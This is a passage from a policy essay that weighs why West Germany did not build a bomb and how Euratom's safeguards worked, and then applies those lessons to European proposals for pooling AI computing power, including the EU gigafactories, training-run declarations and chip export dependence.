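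Kennedy told the British that the United States would consider "hauling out" of Europe if Bonn went back on the 1954 undertaking, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. This suggests that he was prepared to make such a threat, but it is weaker evidence of what Bonn heard. Bonn was not working on a bomb at the time. The one project that might have led to one, a joint effort with France and Italy, had collapsed in 1958, before Kennedy took office, for reasons on the French side. Washington may not have opposed that project. Marina Henke, a professor of international relations at the Hertie School in Berlin, writes in *Germany’s new old nuclear dilemma* that Eisenhower supported it, though Lanoszka says that American officials were uncertain how far it involved nuclear weapons.

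The threat could also backfire. Lanoszka, who thinks American coercion played a much less direct role than scholars have assumed, traces Bonn's interest in nuclear weapons in 1956 to newspaper reports that the Americans were about to cut their forces. If fear of an American withdrawal made Adenauer seek a bomb, threatening to withdraw was a risky way to stop him. Gerzhoy can answer that the cuts reported in 1956 did not depend on whether Bonn gave up the bomb, whereas a conditional threat let Bonn keep the troops by doing so.

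This answer works in theory, but it requires Bonn to have believed the promise as well as the threat. Miller, who largely accepts Gerzhoy's case, notes that it is unclear what kind of assurance was enough. Johnson's decision to drop the MLF left Bonn less assured and led it to show interest in nuclear weapons again, even though American troops had stayed. Miller also asks why West Germany did not expect this pressure and avoid pursuing nuclear weapons in the first place. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for punishing proliferation until the 1970s.

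American pressure is more convincing as an explanation of why Bonn eventually signed the NPT than of why it had no bomb in 1960.

### The American guarantee

An older explanation is that West Germany did not need a bomb because it had American protection. That guarantee was as strong as any the United States has given, and included a treaty, hundreds of thousands of troops and nuclear warheads in West Germany.

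NATO's protection did not remove West German leaders' wish for a nuclear role. Adenauer thought it an "awful" problem that the decision to use nuclear weapons belonged to one man, the American president. According to Henke, Adenauer saw the end of equality within NATO when Washington agreed in 1962 to supply Polaris missiles to Britain but not to West Germany. Protection probably did make a national programme less urgent. Lanoszka, who is sceptical about the alliance's power to curb Bonn, thinks that without NATO West Germany might have had a full-fledged weapons programme.

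The guarantee also gave Bonn something to lose. Its effect is therefore hard to separate from Gerzhoy's explanation, since an American threat to leave had force only because Bonn valued the troops. The dual-key weapons had a similar effect, because they gave the Bundeswehr a nuclear role that it would have forfeited by starting its own programme.

### Opposition at home

The Göttingen physicists' refusal to work on weapons would have slowed any national project. According to Schrafstetter, they called on West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons because of its size and geography, and few people in the wider anti-nuclear movement claimed that the Nazi past gave the country a special duty to do so.

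The anti-nuclear movement was a weak restraint on the government. Adenauer's party and its Bavarian sister party won an absolute majority in the autumn of 1957, the only one in West German history. In 1958, Social Democrats, trade unionists, Protestants and scientists campaigned together against nuclear missiles for the Bundeswehr, but they did not stop the deployment. The Social Democrats hoped to win the state election in North Rhine-Westphalia that July on an anti-nuclear platform, and they withdrew their support for the campaign after losing.

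Public opinion mattered more ten years later. The Social Democrats, who by then firmly supported NATO, took the chancellorship in 1969, and Brandt signed the NPT within weeks. Lanoszka argues that domestic politics explains West Germany's final choices better than American pressure does. The date of the signature fits this explanation, though Brandt's government delayed ratification until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on terms.

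### France and the treaty of 1968

The French refusal is the obstacle most likely to have stopped something that was actually under way. It depended on de Gaulle, though, and a later president could have reversed it. The Americans feared this after France and West Germany signed a friendship treaty in January 1963, and preventing a joint Franco-German bomb became one of the purposes of the MLF. Skogmar adds that France's decision to develop weapons nationally reduced the risk of a Franco-German bomb within Euratom. The inequality that West German officials resented in 1957 therefore also helped keep their country without nuclear weapons.

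The NPT closed the gaps in the 1954 undertaking. A non-nuclear member may not manufacture nuclear weapons anywhere, receive them or accept control over them, so the treaty bans joint production abroad and weapons from an ally as well as a bomb built at home. But the treaty came too late to explain why West Germany had not built a bomb in the 1950s or 1960s.

It arrived just as the temptation to build a bomb might have grown. In 1970 the American political scientist George Quester, whom Lanoszka quotes, estimated that West German power stations would within several years produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. Most of that plutonium would have remained in used fuel, because the Karlsruhe plant could separate only enough for about six. Still, with so much plutonium in storage ponds, West Germany could not rely forever on a lack of material to keep it non-nuclear.

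### Skogmar's verdict

Skogmar concluded in 1999 that Euratom became, in the long run, less a project of European integration than a way to preserve West Germany's status as a state without nuclear weapons. In his account, Euratom's eventual purpose was to check whether Bonn kept its promise to the WEU. He writes that some of the supply and ownership clauses had no practical effect, but that the safeguards worked.

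This is wrong as a statement about Euratom's legal task, because the treaty gave the Commission no power to enforce the 1954 undertaking. Skogmar also uses two time scales that do not fit together well. He calls Euratom a temporary instrument of control, needed until West Germany joined the NPT in 1975, but elsewhere says control became its purpose in the long run. Euratom's inspectors kept checking West German plants after 1975.

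The verdict is more accurate as a description of Euratom's effects, if "safeguarding" means something weaker than preventing. Euratom banned nothing. Its clearest contribution was that its accounts could warn five other governments, several of which had influence in Bonn.

Euratom also made a secret programme harder. Bonn could have built an undeclared reactor and a reprocessing plant, but even without secrecy the FR2 reactor alone had taken several years to build. The easier way was to persuade the operators of civil plants to falsify their logs and hope that international inspectors did not notice. A government willing to act openly would have faced neither difficulty.

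The evidence that Euratom reassured other governments is much weaker. In February 1963, when Euratom's inspectors were already at work, Kennedy still doubted that Bonn would keep its promise, according to the Wilson Center's summary of *President Kennedy to Honorable William Tyler and Honorable Paul Nitze* (1963). In December 1964 Johnson warned the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that if the allies did not solve the German problem, a German teenager might soon grow up into a "little Hitler". In 1966 the State Department still listed West Germany among the countries that might acquire nuclear weapons, although it found that West Germany had little reason to do so.

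Euratom's defenders can reply that none of these men was worried about plutonium missing from Karlsruhe. They feared a change of government or policy, secret help from France, or a West Germany that turned against NATO. Inspectors could not settle fears about what a future chancellor would want, but they could prevent suspicion that the present one was hiding something. There was little plutonium to hide in those years, however, so the inspectors deserve only limited credit for the lack of concern about it.

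The strongest part of Skogmar's case is that Bonn could accept Euratom. In April 1961 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, wrote Kennedy a psychological portrait of Adenauer, which Geppert and Löttel quote. Kissinger thought the chancellor distrusted his own countrymen and aimed to tie Germany so closely to the West that their "volatile tendencies" could not reassert themselves. A chancellor with this aim had a use for common institutions that would outlast him. Euratom served that purpose better than the 1954 undertaking, which singled out West Germany and which Adenauer described as revocable when it suited him.

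Strauss kept warning that discrimination would lead to an authoritarian Germany that sought nuclear weapons, and he compared the restrictions to the Treaty of Versailles, which Germans had resented after 1919. He had an obvious interest in making this threat, but the British ambassador in Bonn reported that West German leaders did fear a demagogue who would exploit their country's inferior position. Euratom gave such a demagogue less to complain about than controls on West Germany alone would have, because its civil inspections also applied in France. By 1967 Bonn was defending Euratom's inspectors against the IAEA, and it is hard to imagine Bonn doing the same for the WEU's arms agency.

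Skogmar is right that Euratom's lasting value lay in its safeguards, which mattered most in West Germany. But he goes too far in claiming that American policymakers succeeded in controlling German nuclear ambitions through Euratom, since it had no influence on joint production or on weapons from an ally. Euratom could show that West Germany was keeping its promise at home, while other restraints gave Bonn reasons to keep it.

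### The record without Euratom

West Germany would almost certainly have had no bomb in 1970 even if the Six had dropped Euratom in 1956. De Gaulle would still have kept France's nuclear programme national, the Americans would have kept control of the warheads, and Adenauer would have had no plan for getting from a reactor to a weapon.

Without Euratom, other governments would probably have known less about West Germany's plutonium. The United States would have supplied fuel under separate agreements with each country and kept its own right of inspection, which it hardly used elsewhere. Those agreements would have covered the enriched fuel that FR2 used after 1965. They would not have covered plutonium made from other uranium, though the supplier of the uranium or heavy water might have set its own conditions. MZFR probably made about 24 kilograms of plutonium a year from natural uranium,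 or about 240 kilograms in the ten years before IAEA verification began. That is enough for 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure, and perhaps no foreign inspector would have counted the fuel that contained it.

That number would have caused trouble even if nobody had diverted any fuel. Soviet diplomats would have had a better argument against West Germany, and the Americans would have had to choose between taking Bonn's word and demanding inspections of only one ally. Washington might then have insisted on its own inspectors, or the IAEA's, much earlier. Japan accepted IAEA inspection without belonging to any regional body, so West Germany might well have done the same under pressure. But it would have had more reason than Japan to resent inspection, and a delay in its ratification of the NPT would have held back other signatories.

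A sceptic can also argue that Euratom made West Germany more capable of building a bomb. It gave Bonn a respectable framework in which to produce and keep plutonium, and its agreement with the United States promised technical advice on reprocessing. But by the late 1950s France, Britain and the United States were selling nuclear technology and wanted West German industry as a customer. West Germany would probably have got its reactors without Euratom, perhaps a little later.

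Euratom's link to the common market is a larger uncertainty. Skogmar thinks an agreement on Euratom was probably a condition for the common market. If he is right, dropping Euratom could have deprived West Germany of its closest economic ties to its neighbours, and a more isolated country might have felt a stronger need for its own weapons. This indirect effect may have mattered more than anything the inspectors found, but historians cannot measure it.

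### The German debate of 2025 and 2026

Geppert and Löttel write that the old consensus on Germany and nuclear weapons has become fragile, because Russia openly threatens nuclear use and American protection looks less certain than ever. Payne (2026) notes renewed calls in January 2026 for German tactical nuclear weapons. Payne doubts that these calls will lead Germany to leave the NPT under present conditions, but stresses that the security situation is changing fast.

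In a podcast interview in February 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz ruled out a German bomb, saying he did not want Germany even to consider one and pointing to the treaties that forbid it. According to Infostart's *Megszólalt Friedrich Merz az önálló német atomfegyverkezésről* (2026), a Hungarian report on the interview, these included the NPT and the Two Plus Four Treaty of 1990. In the 1990 treaty, the two German states and the four wartime allies settled the terms of reunification, and Germany renounced the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The German Historical Institute, in its preface to Krieger's lecture, called this renunciation probably the most important condition for international recognition of German unity.

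The reports of the interview mention neither Euratom nor the 1954 undertaking. Two examples in a podcast don't support much of a conclusion, but Merz's choice makes legal sense because the treaties he named forbid Germany to have nuclear weapons, and Euratom has never forbidden this.

In *No, Germany is not getting the Bomb. Why should it?*, Rombach (2025) lists the barriers to a German bomb as the 1954 protocol, Euratom, the NPT, the Two Plus Four Treaty, the constitution and public opinion. He credits Euratom with ensuring that civil material does not go to other uses, "particularly military". That description fits Germany's position since 1977, when the agreement with the IAEA took effect, better than it fits the 1957 treaty, which would have let a user declare a military purpose.

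Rombach's other arguments resemble those of the 1960s. An open society would find it hard to hide a weapons programme, and Russia would try to stop one before it produced a weapon. A programme would also damage NATO and encourage other countries to follow. He thinks it would need a constitutional amendment, for which the government could not find a two-thirds majority. Polls support him on public opinion. A YouGov survey of 2025 found 49 per cent against a German bomb and 34 per cent in favour, while Henke cites a poll with 64 per cent against and 31 per cent in favour. Opposition at home was too weak to stop the missiles of 1958, but it now seems one of the stronger restraints.

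Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, and Rombach notes that it can no longer produce plutonium on a useful scale. Enrichment is a more plausible route today. Germany is a partner in Urenco, which grew out of the Almelo treaty and runs the centrifuge plant at Gronau, so Euratom and IAEA inspectors now have more reason to watch uranium than plutonium in Germany. A research reactor near Munich also runs on uranium enriched to 93 per cent, although its operator, the Technical University of Munich, plans to apply for permission to switch to fuel enriched below 20 per cent. Henke estimates that a determined government could still field a small arsenal in three to five years, but sees no sign of one that wants to.

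Instead, German leaders are again seeking a share in an ally's weapons. Merz suggested in the February interview that German aircraft could carry French or British nuclear bombs, as German Tornados at the Büchel air base already stand ready to carry American ones. Antena 3's *Avioanele germane ar putea fi echipate cu bombe nucleare franceze sau britanice*, a Romanian report, says that French President Emmanuel Macron offered in 2020 to hold talks on deterrence, but Merz's predecessors, Angela Merkel and Olaf Scholz, did not take up the offer.

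The British half of the idea has a practical problem, because Britain withdrew its last air-dropped nuclear bomb in 1998 and now relies on submarines. France does have nuclear missiles for its fighter aircraft, but Rombach expects that fitting them to the American F-35s Germany has ordered would be politically and technically difficult. France would also have to keep full control of the missiles, because the NPT forbids Germany to accept control of a nuclear weapon from anyone. West Germany accepted the same limit from the Americans in 1958.

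In July 2026 Merz announced that Germany would take part in a French nuclear exercise later that year, according to *Friedrichas Merzas*, a Lithuanian report by 15min. Euratom's inspectors will have nothing to check at the exercise, because the warheads are French defence material.

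## What the case suggests for pooling AI computing power

Governments that cannot build advanced AI alone are in a position somewhat like that of the Six in 1955. They need compute, the processing power of specialised data-centre chips, to train and run AI models, and other countries hold most of it. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's summary of *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Several recent proposals would have such governments share what they have.

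### Current plans

The full *Blueprint*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), proposes that mid-sized economies develop frontier models together. They would pool infrastructure, specialised data and perhaps the first and largest stage of training. The plan relies on talent, and 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

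Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated that a serious attempt would cost roughly 500 billion dollars over four years, more than half of it for about 3 million Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them. The founding members would be the EU, Canada and Australia, since he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He does not expect any of this to happen.

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose a cheaper option, "AI latency". Europe would keep enough shared compute, data and skilled people to build an adequate model quickly if it lost access to foreign ones. They take the idea from nuclear threshold states and use Japan as their example, though West Germany in the 1970s would also fit. Others doubt that middle powers should build models at all. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*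 recommends sharing procurement, standards and verification, while Chatham House thinks that many of them would do best to align with the United States or China.

The EU's AI gigafactories are further along than any of these. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines them as sites with enough capacity to develop and run very large AI models. A consortium builds and operates each site. The EU contributes up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states at least match that. The EU and the states each receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the equipment costs 3 billion euros and the EU and one member state each pay 510 million, each gets 17 per cent of the time and the consortium keeps the other 66 per cent.

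The call for bids to build AI gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026. It could support up to seven sites with up to 10 billion euros of EU and national money, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Eighteen member states, including France, Germany and Italy, have signed the joint purchasing agreement, but the other three founders of Euratom have not. The EU has committed only 1 billion euros, and a further 4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines in December 2026 and February 2027, which give bidders more time than the call first allowed.

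France, Germany and the European Commission also planned a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative for early 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*.

No published author appears to have applied Euratom to AI, so critics have not tested the comparison below. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works, finds that scholars borrow from the IAEA, civil aviation and the physics laboratory CERN, among others. The nearest precedent is a series that draws on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that supplied West Germany's fuel. It begins with Hatz's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*.

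### Euratom's parts and their counterparts

An AI version of the Supply Agency would have first claim on the chips or computing time in its member states and would sign every purchase contract. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, runs the gigafactory scheme but has no such monopoly. It may negotiate framework contracts for advanced processors, but the consortia need not use them. It would not handle two-thirds of the computing time in the example above. The call for bids also lets large foreign cloud companies sign up as early customers, and Open Future found that the call's conditions on European sovereignty may not cover the services these companies provide from a gigafactory.

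Common ownership has almost no counterpart in AI computing. The Council's regulation would have let EuroHPC own its share of the machines for at least five years, but the call for bids provided for the other permitted option, a guaranteed purchase of computing time. Ownership might have been useful here in a way it was not for plutonium. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* warns that foreign firms can buy companies that grew with public support, and gives the example of Silo, a Finnish company that used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chip maker AMD acquired it.

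Applied to AI, declared-use control would require developers to declare their training runs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that they state the total compute used, the model's type and size, the safety tests completed, and any limits on where and how people may use the model. Total compute is easy to check against a site's capacity. A site with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the operator declares only one run of 10²⁵ operations, an inspector can ask what the chips were used for during the remaining quarter of the time. A nuclear inspector can similarly estimate how much plutonium a reactor has produced from its heat output and days of operation.

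The operator could reply that the chips were idle or serving customers, and an inspector could not easily disprove it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that compute treaties depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary quality, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Each year, gigafactory hosts will have to submit only an audit and data on the use of the EU's own share of computing time, whereas West German plants had to send Euratom monthly returns on all their material.

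The equivalent of Euratom's defence exemption would be an exemption for national military models. The gigafactory rules do not exclude security work from the pool, and they let EuroHPC's governing board set special access rules for projects "related to security". A 2025 draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, listed defence among the sectors that need gigafactory compute, but the adopted text leaves it out. The shared sites could therefore be used for military work, which France and its partners ruled out for their joint reprocessing company in 1957.

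American chips now play the role that American nuclear fuel played in the Euratom case. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The United States could attach conditions to those chips as it once did to uranium, and it would face less competition from other suppliers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three makers of the key goods in the AI chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 for nuclear goods with both civil and military uses.

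| Euratom | Counterpart for compute | What the EU had in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Agency with sole right to conclude contracts | Agency that buys and allocates chips or computing time | Joint purchase of part of the gigafactories' time |
| Declared-use control | Checked declarations of training runs | Yearly data on the EU's own share of the time |
| Defence exemption | Carve-out for military models | Exclusion of military systems from the AI Act |
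| American conditions on fuel | Export conditions on chips | Letters of intent with American chip makers |

### Article 84 and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 2(3) exempts systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor.

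Like Article 84, this exempts particular objects rather than countries or industries, and the exemption can end. If an army gives a surveillance system to the police, the act then applies to the system. Euratom's treaty did not define when "special preparation" for defence began, and under the AI Act somebody similarly has to decide whether a purpose is exclusively military. A system with both civil and military uses falls under the act, so a defence ministry has an incentive to keep a separate version for itself.

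The military exemptions in the Euratom treaty and the EU's AI Act take effect at different stages. Plutonium intended for a bomb stayed under inspection until a workshop started processing it, so Euratom could know roughly how much was about to leave its oversight. A ministry that develops a military AI system from scratch never has to tell the Commission about it. The AI Act does require companies to notify the Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but this duty concerns models they place on the market, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that a ministry trained only for its own soldiers.

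Plutonium that went into a French warhead left the civil accounts, because the same metal could not be in two places. An AI model can be copied, so a company can sell it under the AI Act and also give a copy to an army, which then adapts it outside the act. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, urges the EU to regulate AI with both civil and military uses, but this would mean following the army's copy after it leaves the company, where Article 2(3) now ends the act's coverage.

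The AI Act does not reproduce the inequality of 1957, because none of the 27 member states has renounced military AI and all of them can use the military exemption in Article 2(3). Any inequality would have to come from differences in money, chips and skilled people.

### Compute gets cheaper and models can be copied

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. This criticism applies less to Euratom than to the NPT, because Euratom supplied and counted nuclear material and did not ban weapons. But even counting works only if the amount of material needed for a bomb changes little from year to year.

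The compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls quickly as researchers find better training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) shows that estimates of the rate are very uncertain. Threefold and sixfold reductions a year are both plausible. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁶ operations to train a certain model today. The next table shows how many operations a rival would need to match it in later years, and how many chips could do the work in 90 days. The chip counts again assume 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100.

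| Years later | Operations, falling threefold a year | Chips for 90 days | Operations, falling sixfold a year | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 25,700 | 10²⁶ | 25,700 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 710 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 950 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 120 |

After three years, a university might own enough chips to do what had taken one of the largest data centres. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen in the same way, the 8 kilograms required in 1962 would have shrunk by 1965 to about 300 grams at the slower rate and 37 grams at the faster one. The FR2 reactor, which made about 3 kilograms in a good year, would have gone from producing enough for less than half a bomb a year to enough for ten or more.

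Fixed thresholds go out of date just as fast. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to watch many more developers.

These figures make catching up look easier than it is because they cover only the final training run. Leicht notes that experiments and the developer's own AI agents use far more compute. The leading developers also keep improving their models, so large amounts of compute still determine who has the best model in a given year. A pool that controlled compute could influence who gets a capability first, but it could not keep that capability scarce for long.

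Control is weaker still because AI models can be copied. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in May 2026 that these open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. An accounting system like Euratom's would not reveal a theft, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and a stock count would find nothing missing.

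*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's form but not the basis of its knowledge, because the IAEA's authority rests on physical measurement and AI capabilities have no equivalent of the weighed sample. Chips are physical, however, and anyone who steals a model needs many of them to run it for thousands of users or agents at once. Inspectors who counted data centres would therefore learn something about the scale on which a state could use AI, even if they could not tell which models it had.

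### A pool binds members who have no other supply

France had its own uranium and ignored the Supply Agency for almost seven years. West Germany was more tightly bound, mainly because it needed foreign fuel. The gigafactories will bind their members less than Euratom did, because a firm or government that dislikes the access rules can buy its own chips or rent computing time from an American company.

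A project on the scale that Leicht describes would bind its members more tightly, since none of them could pay for it alone. It would be most vulnerable to a bilateral offer from Washington. In 1956 the Americans strengthened Euratom by delaying a separate nuclear agreement with Bonn, but Leicht expects them to weaken a rival AI project, for example by offering a prospective member data centres and an exemption from export controls if it stays out.

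A pool can also hold its members by means other than scarcity. Leicht wants members to irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and sites in advance, and to forfeit their stake in the resulting company if they leave early. Euratom lends this some support, because Bonn accepted a monopoly it disliked partly for the sake of the common market, which gave it a reason to stay unrelated to uranium.

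A member can stay in a pool and still ignore its rules, so this argument holds only for membership. France stayed in Euratom while buying fuel without telling the Agency. Similarly, a member of a compute pool could keep its stake and train a national model on rented chips. To prevent that, the pool would need control over its members' other purchases, which the EU has not proposed for the gigafactories.

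### Checking declarations requires a separate promise not to build

Euratom checked that members used nuclear material as they had declared, which did not rule out a bomb, so the ban on a West German one had to come from the 1954 undertaking and later the NPT. Checking AI training runs against members' declarations would leave the same gap. Suppose a member declares a run of 10²⁶ operations to train a model for attacking computer networks, reports its size correctly and completes the required safety tests. The inspectors would have no grounds to object unless the member had promised not to train such a model.

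Belfield allows for this by proposing both an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT to set out the commitments.

It is hard to say which AI models states should promise not to build, though. The 1954 protocols defined an atomic weapon by its material and design, but a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into other people's systems, and the training run may look the same in both cases. A separate promise adds little if governments cannot define which models it forbids.

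According to the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, which the technology itself did not determine, and settled for the instruments they could agree on. The 1954 definitions fit this account, since they set a limit of 2.1 per cent enrichment and included a broad exclusion for civil work. Those negotiators at least had a physical quantity to argue over. For AI, the obvious substitute is a limit on training compute, but based on the figures above, it would be out of date within about two years.

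States could instead promise not to do certain things with AI, such as attack each other's power grids. Such a promise is easier to write down, but declarations about training would be little help in checking whether states were keeping it. Of the four lessons, this one is the best supported by the Euratom record and the hardest to apply.

### An exemption for one member keeps the others' ambitions alive

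Euratom and the Paris Agreements together amounted to asymmetric pooling, a shared regime that left France's national programme free but kept West Germany's restricted. West Germany remained interested in a bomb after signing the Euratom treaty, as Strauss's 1958 deal with France and Italy showed, and it continued to complain of discrimination.

A compute pool could become unequal even if the law treated all its members alike. Article 2(3) gives every EU member the same freedom, but perhaps only one or two could afford to train a strong military model. The others would pay into shared sites that also helped the stronger members' industries. They would have reason to demand access to the military model or to start their own.

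The West German case can also support the opposite conclusion. France made the exemption a condition of joining, and without it there might have been no inspectors to count West German plutonium. Adenauer's interest in weapons came more from his doubts that American troops would stay than from Article 84. France's insistence on a purely national bomb also ended the one joint project that might have given West Germany a share in a bomb.

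This objection is largely right. Inequality contributed to a grievance that affected Bonn's demands for years, but there is no good evidence that it started a weapons programme. A similar grievance may be more dangerous in AI because a government can act on it sooner. At Karlsruhe, ten years passed between the first reactor and the first reprocessing plant, long enough for chancellors and alliances to change. A member that lost patience with a compute pool could adapt an open model within months.

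### An outside supplier may restrain more than the pool does

If Bonn had revoked its undertaking, the American conditions on fuel would have restrained it more than Euratom's rules would have. A European compute pool would depend on the United States in a similar way, because American companies design the chips it needs.

Washington has already shown how it might use such a position. Leicht writes that in June 2026 the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model, out of concern about cybersecurity at home. Allies lost access even though they were not the target. Leicht thinks the government could withhold chips just as easily.

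At about the same time, the EU was moving closer to the American supply system. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs to AI. The pact has 24 signatories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* says the pact also contributes to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France had opposed joining and called the pact an attempt to colonise Europe. In the Court case of 1971, France defended its plan for an enrichment plant in much the same way, as an escape from a foreign monopoly.

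An outside supplier sets conditions to serve its own interests, which may not match the pool's. The conditions on American uranium forbade military use, a restriction most of the Six also wanted for West Germany. Conditions on chips could instead be designed to stop the pool from competing with American companies. Dependence also encourages buyers to find other sources. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands built their own centrifuge plants in the 1970s, and American fuel conditions then mattered less to them.

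Chips also give a supplier less leverage than fuel does, because a reactor needs more uranium every year or so, while a chip keeps working for years after delivery. Cutting off the supply of chips to a finished data centre does little immediate harm, though the site falls behind as newer chips appear. Relying on a foreign model over the internet is at least as risky as relying on foreign fuel, because the supplier can end access within hours. A pool that owns its chips is therefore safer from sudden coercion than one that rents models, but it remains exposed while it waits for deliveries.

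The Six had little to withhold from the Americans in 1958, but today's coalition would have more, since makers of the most advanced chips everywhere depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Leicht suggests that Europe could threaten to restrict those machines if Washington stopped chip sales, and that Nvidia, which needs them too, would then lobby on Europe's behalf. He calls this a highly risky bet, because it would use up much of the leverage European governments could otherwise use to secure access to American models.
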